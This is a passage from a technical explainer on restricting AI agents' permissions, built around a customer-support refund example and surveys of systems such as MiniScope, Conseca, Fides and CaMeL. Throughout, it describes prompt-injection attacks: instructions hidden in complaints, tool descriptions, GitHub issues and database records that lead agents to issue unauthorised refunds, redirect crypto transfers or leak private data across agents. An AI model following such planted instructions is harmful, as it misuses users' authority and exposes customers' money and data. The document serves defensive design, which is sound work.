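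An attack success rate measures only what agents did in a test, and Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also cover what agents could have done. Suppose Maria's employer uses the bare `create_refund` policy and tests it with a model that ignores the hidden line every time. The attack success rate would be zero, but the agent could still refund any order in the shop, and a new model or a differently worded message might cause it to do so.

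### Harm through permitted actions

None of these systems can stop an agent from causing harm with an action its policy allows. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks from their AgentDojo tests because each persuaded the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell the difference. It's reasonable to leave these attacks out of a test of permissions, but they can still harm customers by putting them in the wrong hotel.

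AgentBound failed to stop an attack that redirected cryptocurrency transfers. A malicious server offered a tool that told the time, but the tool's description included an instruction for the model to send transfers to a different address. The model then made the transfer with a separate, legitimate tool that contacted a permitted service, and only the recipient had changed. AgentBound controls which services a program can contact, so it did not block the transfer. A rule listing the permitted recipients would have blocked it, provided somebody knew those recipients in advance.

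Maria's narrow policy also allows some harm. It blocks the €400 refund, but the agent can still write to the customer on order 1187. If the hidden line were instead an instruction to promise free replacements for life, the agent could email that promise, and the policy would allow it because the recipient, agent and session would all be correct. To prevent that, the employer would have to restrict the agent to approved templates or have Maria read the email before it goes out.

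## Deciding what the agent may do, and when a person must approve

A policy must specify an operation, a resource and a limit. Maria's request for a €40 refund on order 1187 included all three. "Sort out this complaint" would include none, and the agent would have to read the customer's message to find the order number. Whoever sets the permissions for such a request must either do so before anyone knows exactly what the task requires, or wait until the agent has read text that an attacker may have written.

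*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes limiting which resources an agent can access instead of listing the operations it may perform. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. The paper also proposes reusing the access rules a company already has for its staff. Such a rule could keep Maria's agent away from order 2040, but someone would first have to single out order 1187.

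### Templates written in advance

The Agent Access Model, Cloudflare's proposal, relies on a template for each kind of task. Silverlock gives the example of a reconciliation task that may read three named tables and post to one channel. As a formula, the limits on a run are:

```
C = T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ R
```

`T` is what the template permits, `U` what the user may do, `A` what the agent may do, and `R` what the resource owner and the organisation allow. Silverlock calls the result of combining these limits, `C`, the capability ceiling. If the template permits refunds of up to €100 and Maria may refund €500, the ceiling is at most €100.

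The customer can't write to the template, so the hidden line has no effect on it. A careless template author is the more likely problem, since Silverlock notes that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets. A refund template also has blanks for the order number and amount, which the shop has to fill in from Maria's words alone.

Templates can also restrict what an agent writes. In Silverlock's example, the only message the reconciliation agent can post is a stored result containing a status and some totals, with no free-text field. If Maria's agent could fill in only the amount and the order number in a standard email, it could not promise the customer free replacements for life. The email would be stiff, though, and Silverlock reports no tests of how well templates fit real work.

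### Permissions derived from the plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's own plan:

1. Before any task, MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to work out which OAuth scopes permit which operations. A scope that permits everything another does, and more, counts as broader.
2. The agent receives the user's request and submits a list of the calls it intends to make.
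3. A solver, which contains no language model, finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers those calls.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks her. She can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

The solver has to consider all the calls together because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Suppose the shop's `orders.read` scope permits five operations and its `refunds` scope permits six, and either one lets the agent look up an order. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would give the agent both, although `refunds` alone is enough for the whole task. In slightly simplified form, the solver's problem is:

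```
minimise    Σ cost(v) · x(v)        over all scopes v
subject to  Σ x(v) ≥ 1              over the scopes that permit call i, for every call i
```

Here `x(v)` is 1 if the solver selects scope `v` and 0 if it doesn't, and `cost(v)` is the number of operations the scope permits. The total is 11 for both scopes and 6 for `refunds` alone, so the solver selects `refunds`.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope with one operation that deletes every order would score lower than a scope with five operations that only read orders. Developers can substitute another measure, but the solver needs some way to rank scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie, the solver might pick the one Maria would have refused.

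Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. The proprietary models found the best set, by MiniScope's own measure, for 70% to 83% of requests, and the open models did so for 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. The researchers also used the solver to find excessive permissions in six ChatGPT and Claude connectors, which link those assistants to outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete mail, though its interface described only reading mail.

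The agent writes the plan, so anyone whose text reaches the agent can influence the solver's input. MiniScope guards against this by asking the user to approve new permissions. In one example, an email contains an instruction to reply and then delete the email. The agent has only read access at that point, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete, and she can notice that she never wanted a deletion. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, such as a refund on order 2040 under the `refunds` scope.

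### Policies written from trusted context

A language model can write narrower rules than these if it never sees the attacker's text. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system built on this idea. Conseca gives a model the user's request, the tool documentation and any other context the developer has marked as trusted. The model writes a rule for each tool, with a human-readable reason, and ordinary code checks every call against the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the sample policy lets the agent send mail only as Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it forbids deletion.

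If Maria asks for a €40 refund on order 1187, Conseca could produce much the same policy as the narrow one in Cedar. The hidden line could not affect this policy, because the model that writes it never receives the customer's message. But if she types "sort out this complaint", the model has to write a policy without knowing what the complaint is about. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit, using the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

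An attacker can still influence the policy through anything the developer trusts by mistake. The prototype trusts email addresses and file names. Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions, and file names carry a similar risk if people save attachments under the names the sender chose. The rules can also contain ordinary bugs. As printed, the sample rule for recipients looks for `@work.com` anywhere in the address, so it would accept `bob@work.com.attacker.example`. A simpler rule language that can specify how an address must end, which they suggest as future work, would avoid this bug.

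They tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on one planted email, which contained a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test is too small to give a failure rate. The agent also completed two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca than without a policy.

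*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same order to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, predicts what a task will need and sets that as the limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available.

### Review of past runs

Logs show which permissions earlier runs used. Silverlock proposes a Grant Review Loop that compares each template with its record. The loop proposes removing a permission that has gone unused across many successful runs. It proposes adding one if the same refusal keeps occurring in runs that fail, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and accepted changes apply only to future runs.

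Suppose the shop's template allows refunds of up to €500, but in a thousand runs no agent has refunded more than €90. The loop might propose a limit of €100, which would have blocked the €400 refund even though nobody had foreseen it. But a rarely used permission may exist for emergencies. An attacker can also corrupt the evidence. If customers keep planting requests for refunds on other people's orders, the log fills with refusals that may start to look like a legitimate need. Silverlock therefore treats repeated refusals alone as weak evidence.

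| Source of the limits | When they take effect | The hidden €400 refund | Who can corrupt the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | At the start of the run | Blocked if Maria's words supply the order and amount | The template's author, and whoever can influence the blanks |
| The agent's plan (MiniScope) | After the agent plans | Allowed under a `refunds` scope | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
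| Trusted context (Conseca) | Before the agent acts | Blocked if the policy includes the order and amount | Anyone who can write to context marked as trusted |
| Past runs | From the next run | Blocked only if an earlier review lowered the limit | Anyone who can make agents repeat an action |

A company can combine these methods. A template could set the outer limit for all refund tasks, a generated policy could narrow it to order 1187, and a monthly review could show whether the template is still too broad.

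### How the choice of plan changes the permissions

The access an agent needs also depends on how it carries out the task. Suppose the complaint is in Finnish. The agent could translate it with its own model or send it to an online translation service. Both plans lead to the same refund and email, but the second also discloses a customer's message to another company.

Zhou and Zhang express the right choice as a condition:

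```
choose π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G
```

`Π_q(g)` is the set of plans that achieve the goal `g` to at least the quality `q`. `A(π)` is the set of permissions that plan `π` requires, and `G` is the set the agent currently has. For Maria's task:

```
G    = {read the message, read order 1187,
        refund up to €40 on order 1187, email its customer}
A(1) = G
A(2) = G ∪ {send the message to the translation service}
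```

The first plan satisfies the condition and the second does not, so the agent should translate the message itself. If its Finnish is below the required quality, no plan qualifies. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system could then ask for a narrow extension, accept a lesser result or ask the user what she wants.

A tool such as MiniScope can't make this choice, because it receives only one plan. Given the second plan, it would correctly find that the agent needs access to the translation service and ask Maria to grant it. The request would include only permissions that plan needs, but it wouldn't show her that another plan could work without access to the translation service.

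*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. The paper proposes having agents consider privilege while planning, instead of enforcing limits only when they act.

Sometimes no plan clearly needs less access than another, because neither set of permissions contains the other. One plan might read years of a customer's correspondence inside the company, while another sends a single message outside it. The company then has to decide which it would rather allow. Tests tend to leave out such cases. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, human reviewers of ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of agents' tool choices, removed scenarios in which "the privilege contrast is ambiguous".

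For vague requests, Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages. If Maria types "sort out this complaint", the first grant could let the agent read only the message and that customer's orders. The agent would then propose a €40 refund on order 1187, and Maria would decide whether to approve it. The agent may use the message to help identify the order, but not as authorization for a payment. Restricting a source to short answers doesn't remove the risk that its text will be treated as authorization. If a system checks a document to see whether a draft is approved for release, a one-word "yes" can be enough to publish confidential data.

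### Tying an approval to one operation

Agents differ in when they ask the user for approval, and Zhu and colleagues describe four patterns as of late 2025. Claude asked before every call to a tool server that the user had added, and showed the function and its arguments. OpenAI's Codex ran low-risk operations without asking but stopped for approval before high-risk ones, such as using the network. The ChatGPT and Claude connectors asked once, when the user connected a service. Agents that people built for themselves often did not ask at all.

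When the harness asks Maria to approve the refund for order 2040, it should show her the order number, the customer's name, the amount and where the money will go. A general question such as "Allow this agent to make refunds?" omits these details. The harness should take them from the request it is about to send, not from the model's description of that request. Zhou and Zhang would also tell her what any additional access permits and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

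The approval then has to apply to the operation she saw. SUDP, the research system in which a custodian holds the credentials, achieves this by having the user approve a standardised description. Applied to the refund, the procedure might be:

1. The model proposes refunding €40 on order 1187. Software outside the model puts the proposal into a standard form, so that "€40", "40.00 EUR" and 4,000 cents all give the same description.
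2. Maria reads the description and approves it.
3. The custodian checks her approval and carries out the operation that matches it.

If the model next proposes refunding €400 on order 2040, the custodian refuses because the description doesn't match the one Maria approved. The approval should also expire and work only once. These checks guarantee that any refund made under the approval is the one Maria approved, but not that she read the description.

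Approving every operation separately would also mean asking people many questions. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. For example, Maria's approval of the refund could cover looking up the customer's payment method and sending a standard confirmation.

Designers disagree about whether an approval should be able to expand the permissions of a run already in progress. MiniScope and Progent allow this. Silverlock lets a person approve a high-risk action only if it is already within the run's limits, and requires a newly authorized task for anything outside them. Starting a new task is inconvenient when the request is genuine, but the rule stops an attacker from extending a run's permissions by showing a busy employee an alarming message partway through.

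### How many approvals people can handle

Silverlock compares constant approval requests to User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves everything without reading is right 999 times out of a thousand, and so learns that reading is a waste of time. His argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements for agents.

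Zhu and colleagues estimated the number of questions by simulating four kinds of user, with three months of typical Gmail requests generated by a language model. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. If Maria's agent handled 50 complaints a day at those rates, she would answer 9 to 30 questions a day. One simulated user, a language model told to be careful about security, received a quarter as many questions from MiniScope as from a system that asked about each operation separately. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier rates of 10% to 20% for agents that operate screens and websites, and 30% to 60% for sensitive work such as clinical use.

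The user who always chose "Always allow" had to answer only the first few questions. After that, every permission the agent had requested applied to all future sessions. This setting causes the least fatigue, but it comes close to removing the approval control.

The simulation counts questions but can't show whether real people read them. MiniScope's security guarantee assumes that users make sound decisions, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. Zhu and colleagues concede that people may approve overly broad requests.

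A high approval rate in a real product would also be ambiguous. It could mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that almost all the requests are harmless and even careful readers approve them. An employer could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of an attack, such as a request to refund the wrong order, and counting how many employees refuse it.

### Fixed limits or a judgement on each request

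If an agent asks people for approval less often, something else has to decide what it may do. Silverlock would limit the agent's permissions so tightly that few decisions remain. Google has proposed having an AI system judge each request in context.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) presents Google's design as the successor to BeyondCorp. Fixed rules set a minimum level of security. Above them, a reasoning engine evaluates each request based on who is asking, what that person is working on, how sensitive the data is and what has happened recently. It prepares much of this information in advance from personnel records, project assignments and logs, because decisions have to be fast. The engine then allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge, which might require the user to explain the request, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the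 system can withdraw some or all of the user's access.

In the Beyond Zero example, an internal agent called SalesGenie, which may read sales reports, tries to open a confidential strategy document for an employee who handles financial-services accounts in the northeastern United States. The request succeeds under BeyondCorp because the employee and the agent both have valid credentials. Beyond Zero's engine finds that the employee has no work assignment requiring the document, so she must confirm that she intended the request and then get approval from the team that owns the data.

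The best argument for this approach is that it might prevent harm that fixed limits allow. No numerical rule would stop Maria's agent from emailing a promise of free replacements, but a system that interprets the message and her task might. It also doesn't need anyone to foresee every kind of task. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* says that early internal deployments are improving the detection of access abuse.

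Its main weakness is that nobody outside Google can tell how often the engine is wrong. Valente and Zalewski give no error rates, and even low ones matter at this scale. A system making 1,000 decisions a second makes 86.4 million a day, so wrongly challenging one request in 10,000 would interrupt people 8,640 times a day. Failing to challenge a malicious request lets an attack through. Silverlock adds that the text an attacker uses to mislead the agent can also distort what the engine infers about the user's intent.

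Fixed limits don't have that weakness. Before the run starts, an auditor can read the policy and confirm that no refund above €40 is possible, whatever the customer writes. But the policy protects against only what its author thought to restrict, and a coarse one blocks useful work as well as attacks. Silverlock reports no error rates either, and neither paper compares the two approaches.

Google keeps fixed rules and Silverlock writes that the approaches fit together, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The most important question is whether the engine can add permissions or only remove them. Let `C` be what the fixed limits permit and `J` what the engine approves. If an action needs both, the agent can do only what lies in `C ∩ J`, and an attacker who completely fools the engine gains nothing beyond `C`. But Valente and Zalewski describe an "access bubble" that grows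 as well as shrinks with a person's needs. An attacker who fools an engine with that power could gain new access for the agent, limited only by what the fixed rules forbid.

Google's commercial product is more cautious. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a model that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules in plain English. The model can only allow or deny a call, and the company's ordinary access controls still apply. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the product uses the design behind Conseca. But Conseca's model writes a policy once, from trusted context, and ordinary code enforces it. Google Cloud's model interprets the English rules again at every call and also receives the conversation history. If that history includes the customer's message, the model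 checking the call also receives the hidden line.

One of Google Cloud's sample rules forbids automatic refunds above $75. A single line of Cedar can enforce that limit without a model, so the wording of a complaint can't change the result. A model is better suited to checks that code can't express, such as whether an email promises a customer something Maria never offered.

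## Limits that span several actions or several agents

A policy applied to each tool call separately can allow two calls that together cause harm. Suppose Maria's agent may look up any order, because complaints often concern more than one, and may email the customer on order 1187. If the hidden line is an instruction to add the name and address from order 2040 to the reply, the agent can read that order and then send the email. Each call satisfies the policy, but the customer on order 1187 receives another customer's name and address.

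To refuse the email, an enforcement point needs a record of what the agent has read and where each part of the message came from. Checking the email more closely wouldn't help much, because the recipient is correct and an address is the same text whichever order it came from.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak of this kind through GitHub's MCP server. The agent's token covered the user's public repository and private ones. In the public repository, the agent read an issue, which is a report that any GitHub user can post. It then followed an instruction in the issue to read the private repositories and publish details from them in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could view. The token permitted every request the agent made to GitHub. A token for the public repository alone would have prevented the leak. But some tasks need both kinds of repository,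 and for those tasks the limit has to depend on what the agent has already read.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, restricts where data may go after a program has read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft research system called Fides. Fides attaches two labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. For the leaked address, the labels might be:

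```
readers(order 1187)            = {support staff, customer A}
readers(order 2040)            = {support staff, customer B}
readers(email that uses both)  = {support staff}
```

Before an agent sends anything, Fides can check that every recipient is on the list of readers. Customer A is not on the list for the combined email, so Fides blocks it.

Another rule covers actions with consequences, such as refunds. Fides permits them only if no untrusted text could have influenced the model's choice. This blocks the €400 refund on order 2040, but in a simple agent it would also block the €40 refund, because once the customer's message is in the model's input, everything the model proposes afterwards counts as untrusted. Fides avoids this by keeping the message out of the model's input:

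1. The agent fetches the customer's message. The harness stores it as `message_1` and gives the model only that name.
2. The model proposes refunding €40 on order 1187. Its input contains nothing untrusted, so Fides allows the call.
3. The model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to draft a reply to `message_1`. The harness stores the draft as `reply_1` and labels it untrusted.
4. The model proposes emailing `reply_1` to the customer on order 1187. The policy can accept untrusted text in the body as long as the choice of tool and recipient is trusted.

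When the model needs information from the message to choose its next step, it can send the separate model a question whose answer must be yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. Such an answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, although the customer's text can still determine which answer the separate model gives.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, settles the whole plan before the agent reads anything. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program. For Maria's task, it might write:

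```
message = read_message("complaint on order 1187")
reply   = ask_separate_model("Draft a polite reply", message)
issue_refund(order="1187", amount_eur=40)
send_email(to=customer_of("1187"), body=reply)
```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which sources and can check a policy at each tool call. Untrusted data may decide which branch of an if-statement runs, but it can't add a line to the program. No line refunds order 2040, so the hidden instruction can't cause that refund.

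Neither system controls the wording of the reply, so the separate model, which reads the hidden line, could still draft a promise of free replacements for life. Labels also don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts the courier only about parcels that contain medicine, the courier can work out what is in them without receiving any labelled data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every externally visible action once the agent had read anything confidential.

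Limits are harder to enforce when an agent serves several people at once. Suppose Maria and a trainee share a support channel, and only Maria may see customers' payment details. If the agent uses those details to answer her question and later reuses the answer for the trainee, it discloses information he isn't allowed to see. Silverlock suggests labelling every retrieved item and stored answer, then comparing the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking. He doubts that anyone can build this end to end today, because a model doesn't preserve labels when it generates text.

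### What Fides and CaMeL complete, and what they block

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the benchmark that the Progent researchers also used. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without attacks. The "checks" are the label rules, which the researchers also applied to an ordinary agent that doesn't hide untrusted data from its model.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
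|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data lets an agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Fides completed 50% of tasks on average across the four groups, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks. But the ordinary agent completed 84% without checks, so the loss is larger than the "modest" one Costa and colleagues describe in their conclusion. Their description fits somewhat better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. With o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 percentage points.

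The security result is better. The researchers counted 152 successful injected attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against Fides with its checks turned off, and none with them on. However, they marked a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result therefore shows that Fides enforces labels reliably, but a company would have to assign its own labels without knowing which data future attacks will use.

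Most of the work that Fides blocked was work it is designed to block. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment. An instruction that the user wants the agent to follow has the same label as one an attacker planted, so Fides blocks both. Maria's agent would be blocked in the same way if she typed "refund whatever this customer is owed".

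The figures also overstate the model's success on some of the completed tasks. In one, the user asks for a new password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The model had the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which Fides had hidden as untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

The newest results for CaMeL come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested it in October 2026 on systems where one agent hands work to others. They adapted AgentDojo for this purpose and ran CaMeL separately on each agent:

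| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The average loss was smaller for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points, but these two models also had little to gain from CaMeL on the attack benchmark. They could still be unsafe without it, because that benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model.

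The test also used CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, so it measured whether an attacker could add an action to the plan, not whether CaMeL would stop an email containing the wrong customer's address.

CaMeL has trouble with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. The planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so every tool needed an exact description of its output format. CaMeL also has the same trouble as Conseca with vague requests such as "sort out this complaint".

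### Permissions that shrink after a sensitive read

Fides and CaMeL track individual values. The Trust Ratchet in Silverlock's Agent Access Model instead removes permissions from the whole run once the agent reads protected data. For the refund task it might work as follows:

1. Before the run, the policy lists the protected reads and the permissions that each one removes. Reading a customer's record might close every outgoing channel except email to the customer on order 1187.
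2. The agent requests the record. The harness fetches it but doesn't yet pass it to the model.
3. Every enforcement point, including the harness and the network filter, switches to the narrower permissions. They discard stored decisions, stop work that began under the old permissions and close connections that the new ones forbid.
4. Each enforcement point confirms the change. If a confirmation is missing, the harness keeps holding the record.
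5. The harness passes the record to the model. The removed permissions come back only in a newly authorized task.

The harness waits because an agent can send data out moments after receiving it. Silverlock's example is the nightly reconciliation agent, which is allowed to open support cases with an outside payment processor. A ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a case. By then the agent has read a protected report, so the run has lost its permission to open support cases. The harness blocks the call, and the network filter would independently block a direct connection.

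An agent could try to get around the ratchet by starting a new task and passing protected data to it. Silverlock therefore requires the new task to start in the restricted state if its input includes such data, unless an authorized step has lowered the data's classification.

The ratchet is easier to audit than labels because it doesn't require a record of where each word in an email came from, but it is also cruder. After reading the customer's record, Maria's agent couldn't ask the courier about the parcel, even if the question contained only a tracking number. Labels could allow that question by listing the courier as a permitted reader of the tracking number. Under the ratchet, the agent would have to plan to contact the courier before reading the record.

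A poorly chosen ratchet can also fail to stop the leak it was meant to prevent. If the agent can still email the customer on order 1187 and read order 2040, it can send the first customer the second customer's address. To prevent this, the policy would also have to block access to other orders or restrict the email to a template. Silverlock acknowledges that the ratchet can't prove that a permitted output is safe and that a broad ratchet will block harmless work.

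### Passing part of the task to a sub-agent

An agent can give part of its work to another agent, usually known as a sub-agent. Suppose the refund agent asks a payment agent to make the refund and an email agent to write to the customer. The authority for the refund should narrow at each step:

```
Maria           refund up to €500 on any order
refund agent    read the message; refund up to €40 on order 1187; email its customer
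payment agent   refund up to €40 on order 1187
```

OAuth token exchange can record this chain by placing one actor claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request, and the inner actor is the agent that passed the work on. Under RFC 8693, inner actors are for information only. The refund service must base its decision on Maria and the payment agent, so the standard has no way to enforce a rule such as "refuse any refund that an outside company's agent started".

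Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes an extension for such rules. It builds on transaction tokens, which are tied to one transaction and its original details. When an agent passes work on, the receiving agent asks a central token service to replace the token before it calls the next service. For the payment agent, the main fields of the replacement might be:

```
{
  "txn": "refund-task-91",
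  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "tctx": { "order": "1187", "max_eur": "40.00" },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "payment-agent",
    "originator": "refund-agent",
    "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 }
  }
}
```

The token service may narrow the scope but never widen it. It can't change Maria's name, the transaction identifier or the agent that started the chain. It updates the record of the current agent and adds one to the hop count, so a company can stop agents from passing work around indefinitely. A token can also include the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. This prevents an unverified outside agent from gaining the standing of a trusted internal one by sending its request through that agent.

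In nested OAuth tokens, the outer `act` identifies the current agent, but in Raut's tokens `act` always identifies the original one. A service that reads the wrong field would apply the payment agent's limits to the refund agent or the reverse. The hop count can also be too low, because an agent may pass on the token it received without requesting a replacement, unless the company forbids this. Raut's proposal is an individual draft without the backing of a working group, and the May 2026 version was set to expire on 23 November.

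Both methods require a call to a central server whenever an agent narrows its authority. Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without asking anyone. They rely on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and some text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. The refund service keeps a secret key `K` and issues the first code. Each new restriction then uses the previous code as its key:

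```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "refunds for maria, session-7f3a")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 1187")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 40 EUR")
```

The refund agent holds `s1`. It adds the €40 limit on the amount, computes `s2` and gives the payment agent that code along with the text of all the restrictions. The refund service uses `K` to recompute the chain and checks that the result matches `s2` and that the request meets every restriction. If the payment agent deletes the €40 limit, it needs `s1` to produce a matching code, and it can't calculate `s1` from `s2`. Adding "amount <= 400 EUR" doesn't raise the limit, because the €40 restriction still applies.

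Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a research system that uses macaroons and automatically selects the initial scope. The hashing in macaroons prevents sub-agents from widening that scope, but it can't correct an initial scope that is too broad. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, and its restrictions identify the agents in the chain only if somebody includes their names.

### How an injected instruction crosses between agents

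One agent can pass an attacker's instruction to another even when the chain of tokens is correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which included an injected instruction. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and passed the summary to a notification agent, which sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

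CaMeL worked as intended inside each agent. The coordinating agent treated the database records as untrusted data, but it included the summary in its request to the notification agent. An agent protected by CaMeL trusts its user's request, and a sub-agent's "user" is the agent that called it, so the summary lost its untrusted label when it reached the notification agent. In Maria's task, the refund agent could make the same mistake by pasting the customer's complaint into its instructions to the email agent.

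The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which keeps its labels and stays in variables that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, so a planning model can't mix the two by mistake. The refund agent would send "email the prepared reply to the customer on order 1187" as an instruction and the reply itself as data.

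When CaMeL ran separately on each agent, every attack that succeeded crossed a boundary in this way. Multi-CaMeL stopped all of them. It lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, a small drop compared with the one caused by CaMeL itself. It works only if every agent in the chain follows the protocol, which is easier to arrange inside one company than with an outside supplier's agent.

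### Two agents and one €40 limit

Suppose the refund agent divides the complaint between two payment agents, one for a damaged mug and one for late delivery. It gives each a token that allows refunds of up to €40 on order 1187. Each agent refunds €40 and stays within its limit, but the shop pays out €80 in total.

The agents need a common budget. Zhou and Zhang explain that checking the balance and reserving the money must happen as one indivisible step, or both agents might find €40 left before either records a payment. In a database, a single command can do both:

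```
UPDATE budgets
SET    reserved = reserved + 4000
WHERE  task = 'refund-task-91'
AND    spent + reserved + 4000 <= 4000;
```

The amounts are in cents. If both agents reserve at the same moment, the database updates the row for one of them first. For the other, the total would now be 8,000, so the command changes nothing and the enforcement point refuses the refund. The rest of the procedure depends on the refund service's reply:

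- If the service confirms the payment, the enforcement point moves the €40 from reserved to spent.
- If the service definitely refused the payment, the enforcement point releases the €40.
- If no reply arrives, the €40 stays reserved, because the customer may already have the money.

Payment software usually handles a missing reply by giving each refund an identifier and sending the same identifier with every retry. If the service has already paid `refund-1187-a`, it doesn't pay again when it receives that identifier.

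An agent can bypass this protection against duplicate requests even when there is no attack. Ordinary software repeats the same request after a timeout, whereas a model receives the timeout as text and then chooses what to do next. If a €40 refund times out, the model might try two refunds of €20, or use another tool to issue €40 in store credit. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a request doesn't share the first one's identifier. The service would treat it as new, and if the first refund had gone through, the customer could receive €80 in total.

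The common budget helps here because it works even if the agent doesn't repeat the same request. While the first €40 stays reserved, the enforcement point refuses the two €20 refunds. This works only if every tool that can compensate a customer draws on the same budget, including the one for store credit. The harness can also handle timeouts by repeating the original request with its original identifier before the model can choose another action.

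Somebody still has to find out whether the first request went through. The harness can query the refund service, but Zhou and Zhang note that a service may block duplicates without reporting whether the original succeeded. The €40 then stays reserved until a person checks the account, and the customer may be waiting for a refund that was never sent. This delay is usually better than paying twice. A shop can sometimes recover a second refund, but it can't recall an email that disclosed somebody's address.

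### Limits that a token can't hold

Existing standards can put many of these limits in a token. The others depend on events that happen after an authorization server issues it:

| Limit | Where a service can find it | What supports it today |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting for whom | In the token | Token exchange |
| The order and the most that one request may refund | In the token | Rich Authorization Requests |
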